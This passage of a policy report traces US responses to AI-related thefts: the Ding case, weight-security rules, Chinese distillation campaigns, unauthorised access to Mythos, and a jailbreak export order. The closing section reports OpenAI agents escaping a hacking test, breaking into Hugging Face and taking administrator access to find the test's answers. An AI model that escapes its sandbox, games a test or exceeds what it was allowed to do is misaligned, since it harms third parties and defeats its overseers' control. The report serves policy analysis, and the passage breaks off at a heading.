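Prosecutors also relied on the fact that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen those files, and that moving them to another device was not a second theft. He also doubted that prosecutors had presented the December download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

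On August 20, 2026, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions but left the seven theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The judge sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding also had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. By October, the Justice Department was appealing to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding was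 appealing to overturn the rest.

After the verdict, an FBI official called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, but the conviction on those charges stood for less than seven months. In *AI 2027*, the White House knows that China took the weights. In Ding's case, prosecutors had his own presentations and devices and still could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that he meant to help the Chinese government. Officials could impose a mandate on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction needs, but a theft by one ambitious engineer is less likely to alarm them than a proven operation by a foreign state.

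### What the Economic Espionage Act requires of a lab

The two offences in the Act apply to the thief and do not require a developer to limit access to its designs, watch for unusual copying or report a theft. Prosecutors did not charge Google, and FBI officials praised its cooperation.

The Act puts some indirect pressure on companies to protect their secrets, because prosecutors can lose a case if the owner took no reasonable steps to do so. The incentive is weak, and the standard is not demanding, since the jury accepted Google's measures even though they had missed a year of copying. A lab could meet that standard and still be far from able to stop the state attackers described in the two forecasts.

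Private lawsuits also put no security duty on the company that sues. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model before moving to OpenAI. A court can order a defendant in such a case to return files or pay damages. Other recent prosecutions have been about hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and the detention of an Nvidia employee in a Taiwanese smuggling investigation. Both cases concern controls on where chips and servers may go, and neither depends on how well a lab guards its secrets.

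### Sanctions on Ding's backers

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures". IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) does not list Rongshu, the company that had offered Ding a job, among the five.

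The Office of Foreign Assets Control's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) blocks the MiraclePlus funds' property, prohibits almost all transactions with them apart from importing goods, and bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their equity or debt. These sanctions are legally binding on American banks and investors, but they do not change what Google has to do to protect its designs.

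The US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which authorizes these sanctions, became law in January 2023, almost a year before Google discovered the theft. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies in an unrelated case, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

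### The four tests

The theft clearly triggered the sanctions. Officials cited it, and the sanctions targeted the company Ding founded and the investors who backed it. The law already existed, but the State Department would have had no reason to use it against these five without the theft. However, the sanctions are not a security mandate, because they place no duty on AI developers.

Whether a rule about the labs' own security passes the first test, knowledge of the theft, depends on the rule's date. The FBI knew about the theft by January 6, 2024, and it became public on March 6. President Biden's executive order on AI came out in October 2023, before Google had found the main uploads, so this case cannot have influenced it. Any later rule could pass the test.

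The content of such a rule would be better evidence of the case's influence than whether the rule cites it. A rule that addressed what went wrong at Google would cover chip designs and internal documents, limit how many employees can open them, and require someone to review unusual uploads. A rule that protected only model weights would not have covered anything Ding took.

The fourth test applies only to a particular rule, and the Colonial Pipeline case helps explain why the theft might not lead to one. TSA's emergency power applied to pipeline companies, while the powers the Justice and State Departments used after the theft applied to Ding and his backers. The departments could therefore respond forcefully without changing any lab's obligations.

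## Federal rules on protecting model weights, 2023–2025

The federal government also began to impose duties on the labs themselves while Ding was still working at Google. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would guard their model weights, and three months later President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report how they protected theirs. No official is known to have heard of OpenAI's forum breach by then. By mid-May 2025, the Trump administration had revoked the reporting requirement. It had also announced that it would not enforce a second rule, two days before companies had to comply with it.

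### Seven companies promise to guard unreleased weights

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). To guard against theft, they would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". According to JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, each company would treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The companies would also encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties.

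Each company's insider-threat programme had to be consistent with the protection it already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so the standard depended on the company's existing practice. At Google, Ding had recently uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files under that existing protection without being noticed.

The text reposted in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* also committed the companies to joining a forum for sharing information about emerging threats. It gave an attempt to get around a model's safeguards as an example of a threat and did not mention break-ins. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them.

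The LLaMA leak is the only incident covered so far that officials clearly knew about in July 2023, and the weights commitment would have done little about it. The commitment concerned weights that a company keeps to itself, and Meta had chosen to give LLaMA to outside researchers. Meta could sign without changing its approach, and three days before the announcement it had published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for commercial use. The commitment also didn't cover algorithmic secrets, such as those OpenAI had lost that spring.

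### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Akin Gump's note, published on the day of the commitments, described a broader executive order in development, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception.

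Each company had to tell the government about three things:

- its training activities, including how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats"
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report their location and capacity. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. Running constantly at that speed, it would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

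The reporting duty got its legal force from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. The act allows the government to demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and makes wilful refusal a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The reporting duty was a security mandate because it concerned the labs' security and carried a penalty.

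The duty was weak because a company could comply by accurately describing poor defences, without having to improve them. TSA had started with reporting requirements for pipelines and then required specific protections, but Commerce never went beyond reporting. The order's list also left out past breaches, so OpenAI could have described every protection on its weights without mentioning the hacker who read its forum.

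Biden justified the order in general terms, citing AI's risks to national security along with fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. The section that created the reporting duty does not mention a theft from a lab. A separate part of that section, about foreign customers of American cloud companies, mentions hostile hackers, but it is based on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in April 2015.

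### The plan for quarterly reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a standing rule. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (BIS, 2024) presented the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities" at the frontier of AI research.

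The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would require a company to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, including some about the protection of weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing.

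BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the duty fell mainly on companies preparing the next generation of models. The bureau estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

Its reasons mostly concerned military supply. Makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and hard for an enemy to disable or manipulate. Theft appeared last, in a passage about preparing for adversaries who might use the models against the United States. The reports would help officials ensure safeguards "to prevent the theft or misuse" of models by foreign adversaries or non-state actors.

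By then the Ding indictment had been public for six months and the forum breach for two. If either had shaped the rule, the most likely sign would be a clause that was not in the executive order. The one candidate is a fourth topic that BIS listed for its questions, which does not appear in the order's section on reporting. It covers other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS could have used that wording to ask about intrusions, but it did not require companies to report them. Rules often include catch-all clauses like this one, and nothing in the notice connects it to Google or OpenAI.

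### Trump revokes the order

The Commerce Department had not finalized the proposal when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Biden's order the same day through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). In a fact sheet later that week, the White House argued that Biden's order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on AI companies and would stifle innovation.

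That complaint was about the whole order, which covered subjects from civil rights to immigration. It is a weak argument against the reporting duty alone, because a few hundred hours of paperwork a year is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. A better argument is that the reports gathered descriptions of every leading lab's defences in one government office without changing those defences. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

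The timing fits poorly with the theory that thefts lead to mandates. The government imposed the reporting duty when officials apparently knew nothing of the forum breach, and removed it six months after the breach became public. However, the revocation had a cause unrelated to either theft. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to repeal the order, and Trump won the election. The episode shows only that two publicly known thefts did not create enough support to keep even a light requirement in place after a change of president. It doesn't show that officials weighed the breach and decided it was unimportant.

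The Defense Production Act remained in force after the revocation, so Commerce could send the labs another survey without a new law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but its oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

### An export control on closed weights

A week before leaving office, Biden's administration had issued a second rule, with a different legal basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly governed which countries could buy advanced AI chips. It also added an entry, number 4E091, to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.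 Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* described these as the first export controls on model weights.

A developer would have needed authorisation to send such weights to a data centre abroad or move them between foreign countries. The rule offered exceptions and a special status for approved foreign data centres, subject to security conditions. Companies could therefore have kept weights in many foreign countries if the recipient and the site qualified. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the arrangement as a tiered security framework for access to the most advanced American technology.

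The export control came closer to requiring real protection than the reporting duty had. A lab with copies of its model in several data centres is only as secure as the weakest of them, and a foreign intelligence service may find a site abroad easier to enter than one in the United States. But the security conditions applied only to weights held abroad, so a lab that kept its weights on American servers could have complied with only RAND's SL1 security. The rule could have hindered the theft in *AI 2027* only if OpenBrain's servers were abroad.

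BIS justified the rule by the harm the models could do in the wrong hands. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added an economic aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It also asserted that countries of concern were already using AI, including American-made AI, for surveillance and other purposes. These reasons for keeping weights from adversaries do not depend on any past theft from a lab.

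### A rule that Commerce never enforced

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. On May 13, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Industry and several American allies had objected to the rule, mainly because of its limits on chips. The rescission also removed the control on weights, and in its stated reasons the department did not address whether weights stored abroad needed protection.

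The announcement did not legally rescind the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined it a year later. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had published two versions of the press release, one saying it "announced" a rescission and the other saying it "initiated" one. Commerce admitted to GAO that it had only started the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. It had, however, instructed its staff not to enforce the rule. GAO concluded that this instruction was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

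For eighteen months, a US control on the export of closed weights was legally in effect, but nobody enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended the control when it took effect on November 19, 2026, and it states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule deletes entry 4E091.

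The same document tightens controls on hardware. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. The administration was evidently willing to regulate to keep AI from China, but it chose to regulate access to the chips that train models and dropped the licence requirement for the finished weights.

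### The AI Action Plan and the defence contractors

Trump's own policy on lab security appeared in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan assigns tasks to federal agencies but imposes no duties on labs. A short section on protecting AI innovations recognises security risks to American AI companies, their staff and their intellectual property. It recommends that the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with leading developers to help them guard against hackers and insiders. Another section calls for new technical standards for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use.

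Congress went further in December 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that authorises defence spending. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to require contractors to follow it by amending its procurement rules or taking similar action. The section covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must address insider threats, tampering, supply chain risks and theft, and it should build on the department's existing cybersecurity rules for contractors.

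This measure fits the two known thefts from closed labs better than any other federal measure up to the end of 2025. Its definition of the technology includes source code and the methods and algorithms used to develop a model, as well as weights. The hacker who read OpenAI's forum took information of that kind, but it is less clear that the definition covers the hardware designs Ding took. The measure also works through defence contracts, as the president does in *AI 2027*. It could apply widely, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in June or July 2025.

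The law is weak because it applies first to the department. Labs have no new duties until officials finish the framework and put it into contracts, and a lab that dislikes the terms can decline the work. Section 1513 mentions no incident, and its instruction to extend existing contractor rules suggests that Congress was adding AI to an established system.

### The order of events

| Date | Incident or federal measure | Effect on the labs' duties |
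|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | LLaMA's weights leak publicly | None |
| April 2023 | OpenAI tells its staff, but not law enforcement, about the forum breach | None |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies promise to guard unreleased weights | Voluntary |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Commerce must require reports on weight security |
| January 6, 2024 | FBI searches Ding's home | None |
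| January 26, 2024 | Commerce sends its mandatory survey | Surveyed companies must answer |
| March 6, 2024 | Ding's indictment becomes public | None |
| July 4, 2024 | The New York Times reveals the forum breach | None |
| September 11, 2024 | Commerce proposes quarterly reports | None unless made final |
| January 13, 2025 | The Diffusion Rule takes effect | Licences for exporting closed weights, with compliance due in May |
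| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Reporting duty ends |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Export control lapses in practice |
| July 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | None |
| December 2025 | Congress passes section 1513 | Contract terms to follow |

Neither the forum breach nor the Ding case meets the first test, knowledge, for either 2023 measure. The FBI learned of Ding's theft twenty days before Commerce sent its survey, but the executive order had already set the survey's subject and deadline.

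The LLaMA leak passes the knowledge test for everything in the table, and it may have influenced one phrase in the executive order, the requirement to report who possesses a model's weights. Such a requirement makes sense after a developer has lost track of its copies. But the order does not mention the leak, and the White House was already negotiating with the labs about AI risks in spring 2023, so it is also hard to show that the leak passes the fourth test.

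Officials knew about all three incidents by the time of the later measures, so it matters more whether those measures cited the incidents and whether they were already planned. The quarterly reports carried out an order that was ten months old. The Diffusion Rule extended chip controls that BIS had been building since October 2022, and its published reasons concern what adversaries could do with a model. Officials may have had classified evidence of other thefts, which would not appear in any of these texts. On the public evidence, none of the three incidents triggered a federal rule on the labs' security between 2023 and 2025.

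## Copying and unauthorised use of models without taking their weights

In 2026, American companies and officials publicly accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models. They said the developers had opened accounts under false identities, asked the models millions of questions and trained their own models on the answers, all without breaking into any lab. In the same year, outsiders used an Anthropic model that the company was withholding from the public, and the Commerce Department issued a binding order restricting access to two of Anthropic's models.

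### How copying through a public interface works

This kind of copying is called distillation. To train a weaker model, a developer can collect a stronger model's answers, have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, or have it write out the reasoning behind an answer so that the weaker model can learn the steps. Labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the method as widely used and legitimate.

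Distilling a model produces only an imitation of it, while stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself. The distiller also has to supply a model to train and the chips to train it on, and the lab can see every question and close the account. RAND's security levels are of little help here because they describe how well a lab guards its weights. A lab at SL5 could still have its model's abilities copied through distillation, because it sells the model's answers to the public.

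Anthropic calls the copying illicit because the Chinese developers got access through resellers who ran networks of fraudulent accounts. The developers used resellers because Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development, and that the copying lets Chinese labs catch up despite US limits on chip exports.

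Critics object to calling distillation "theft". An analysis from Fudan University (2026) describes it as a widely accepted technique that American labs have recast as stealing. The labs are also in an awkward position to complain, because artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. The fake accounts are a better argument for the American side than the distillation itself, since a company that disguises its identity presumably knows that the seller would refuse to serve it.

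### What the companies alleged

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used disguised methods to get around its defences. In the same month, Google reported a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, and called the campaign intellectual property theft. Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

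Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. On February 23, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a letter dated June 10, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

| Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it wanted, according to Anthropic |
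|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and the reasoning needed for long tasks |

Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

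Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It said some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records. The number of exchanges also does not show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges in the February post, so its use of Claude alone can hardly explain its success. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* noted in the spring that the public evidence did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese lab.

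### What the government alleged, and how China replied

On July 22 the government repeated the accusation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its K3 model, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Fable had then been on sale for less than four weeks in total, so Moonshot had little time to collect its answers and train on them. According to Park (2026), *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced servers in Thailand to get around export controls, and the company had not responded.

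On September 8 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: the four in the table, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy and had gone on since at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They listed the American models each company had copied, including 18 for Moonshot. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the distilled data.

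The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, which they thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this is a weaker claim than saying the state directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Chinese officials rejected the US accusations. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy dismissed the White House's first accusation, in April, as "pure slander". In July, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry rejected the September advisory the day after its release, arguing that the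 claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique.

### Penalties for the copiers and advice for the labs

Kratsios set out the administration's policy in a memo on April 23, 2026. He promised to share information about the campaigns with American labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Alibaba's campaign continued for another six weeks, by Anthropic's dates.

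The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign organisations responsible, and would create a public list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that American companies need a licence to supply. The president could also freeze their assets. For the labs, the bill offers voluntary measures, namely best practices and a confidential channel for sharing information with the government.

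A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, came out on October 22, sponsored in the House by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. Harrigan told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that other countries could stay 6 to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending. He worried that they could then overtake it if the American market faltered.

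The September advisory did not bind the labs either. The agencies recommended better detection, more intelligence sharing and, more controversially, subtly altered answers for users a lab suspects of copying. According to MeriTalk, a CISA official said the agency would "strongly urge" AI companies to act.

The government was also slow to punish those who copied models. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that US officials nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List for helping China's military and intelligence services. The White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. As of mid-October, the government had still not listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

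The November export rule on remote access to advanced chips bound companies, but it applies to the supply of computing power. Kratsios's complaint about Moonshot involved both servers and copying, and the rule addresses the servers more directly. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

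Meanwhile, the labs tightened their own defences. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the chip rule, had delayed Chinese releases such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The labs had a commercial reason to do this without a mandate, because successful copies compete with their models at a lower price.

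### The four tests applied to distillation

The evidence is good on all four tests that the distillation campaigns led to the memo and the two bills. Officials knew about the copying because the labs told them. The memo and the bills are explicitly about it, and their contents fit the problem. The first bill dates from April 15, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic published their accusations. Concern about Chinese copying of American technology is older, but nothing suggests that a measure on distillation was already under way before the accusations.

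But neither the memo nor the bills would impose a security mandate on the labs. Officials treated the labs as victims and threatened to punish the Chinese companies, much as they did with Ding's backers. This may be why the labs were so forthcoming. OpenAI did not report its 2023 forum breach to law enforcement, but in 2026 it and Anthropic took their complaints to Congress, whose likely remedies would target their competitors.

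This is evidence against a simple version of the prediction, in which officials who believe that China is taking American AI respond by regulating the labs. The three agencies publicly said they believed this, and the government could have responded by requiring labs to verify customers' identities before selling them large amounts of access.

The copying is much weaker evidence about how governments would react to a theft of weights. The copiers got only imitations of the models, and the agencies did not accuse the Chinese state of running the campaigns. The copying also exposed no security flaw in a data centre that a rule could require a lab to fix. *AI 2027* describes a foreign state stealing the weights of the best model, and officials might react quite differently to that.

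### Outsiders get into Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to a limited number of companies for testing. A handful of people in a private online chat group gained access the same day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. One of them also worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in, Fortune (2026) reported.

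There is good evidence that the group gained access, since its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, as The Next Web noted. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The members had used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and nobody reported that they had obtained the weights.

No federal agency is known to have imposed a requirement on Anthropic because of this intrusion. The government did impose a requirement on the company in June, apparently for another reason.

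### The export order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

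Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that much weaker ones could do the same.

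The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and, according to DW, had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

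For eighteen days, the federal government legally restricted who could use a lab's models. That makes the order a narrow security mandate, though it set no standard for protecting weights. The jailbreak report probably triggered it. Officials knew about the report, and only ten days before the restriction, the president had signed an executive order that relied on voluntary cooperation with the labs. The order's content fits this explanation less well, because a jailbreak works for Americans too. The citation test is hard to apply because the government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out. The episode resembles the part of *AI 2027* in which a model's hacking skill prompts the first security terms in OpenBrain's contract, before any theft.

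The White House may have had a second reason for the order. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would explain why the order singled out foreigners. But Anthropic denied that China had come up in its talks with the government about the order, according to AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos*, and no official has publicly confirmed the suspicion.

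The forecasting service FutureSearch put the chance that a China-linked organisation had obtained meaningful access at about 20 per cent. It thought the suspicion might concern SK Telecom, a South Korean company that Anthropic had given access. Officials could have acted on the suspicion even if it was mistaken. If Albergotti's source is right, fear of Chinese access helped bring about a binding order on an American lab, which is closer to what the two forecasts predict than anything the government did about distillation.

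## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, and Congress responds

Three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share models and datasets. Two days later, members of Congress introduced the first bill linked to the break-in. By early December they had three large proposals for regulating frontier developers, none of which had become law.

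### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced the break-in first, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's production systems. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it was still checking whether the agent had reached customer or partner data. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agent.

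On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, when the models found a way out of the test environment and onto the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. One was GPT‑5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated and encrypted.

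OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, gives the fullest timeline. The agents had working Hugging Face credentials by July 10 and were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers a day later. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol also copied some private test data into a public dataset. From July 13 the agents worked on OpenAI's network again, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

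An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. The next day, its staff linked the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed the incident on July 21. It also told the maker of the software whose flaw the models had exploited, and began notifying other online services where the models had used people's accounts. The July announcement does not mention a report to law enforcement or any other government agency.

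OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service, the security team opened an incident, removed some exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the other team's observation was, and the hacking tests resumed.

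### A containment failure

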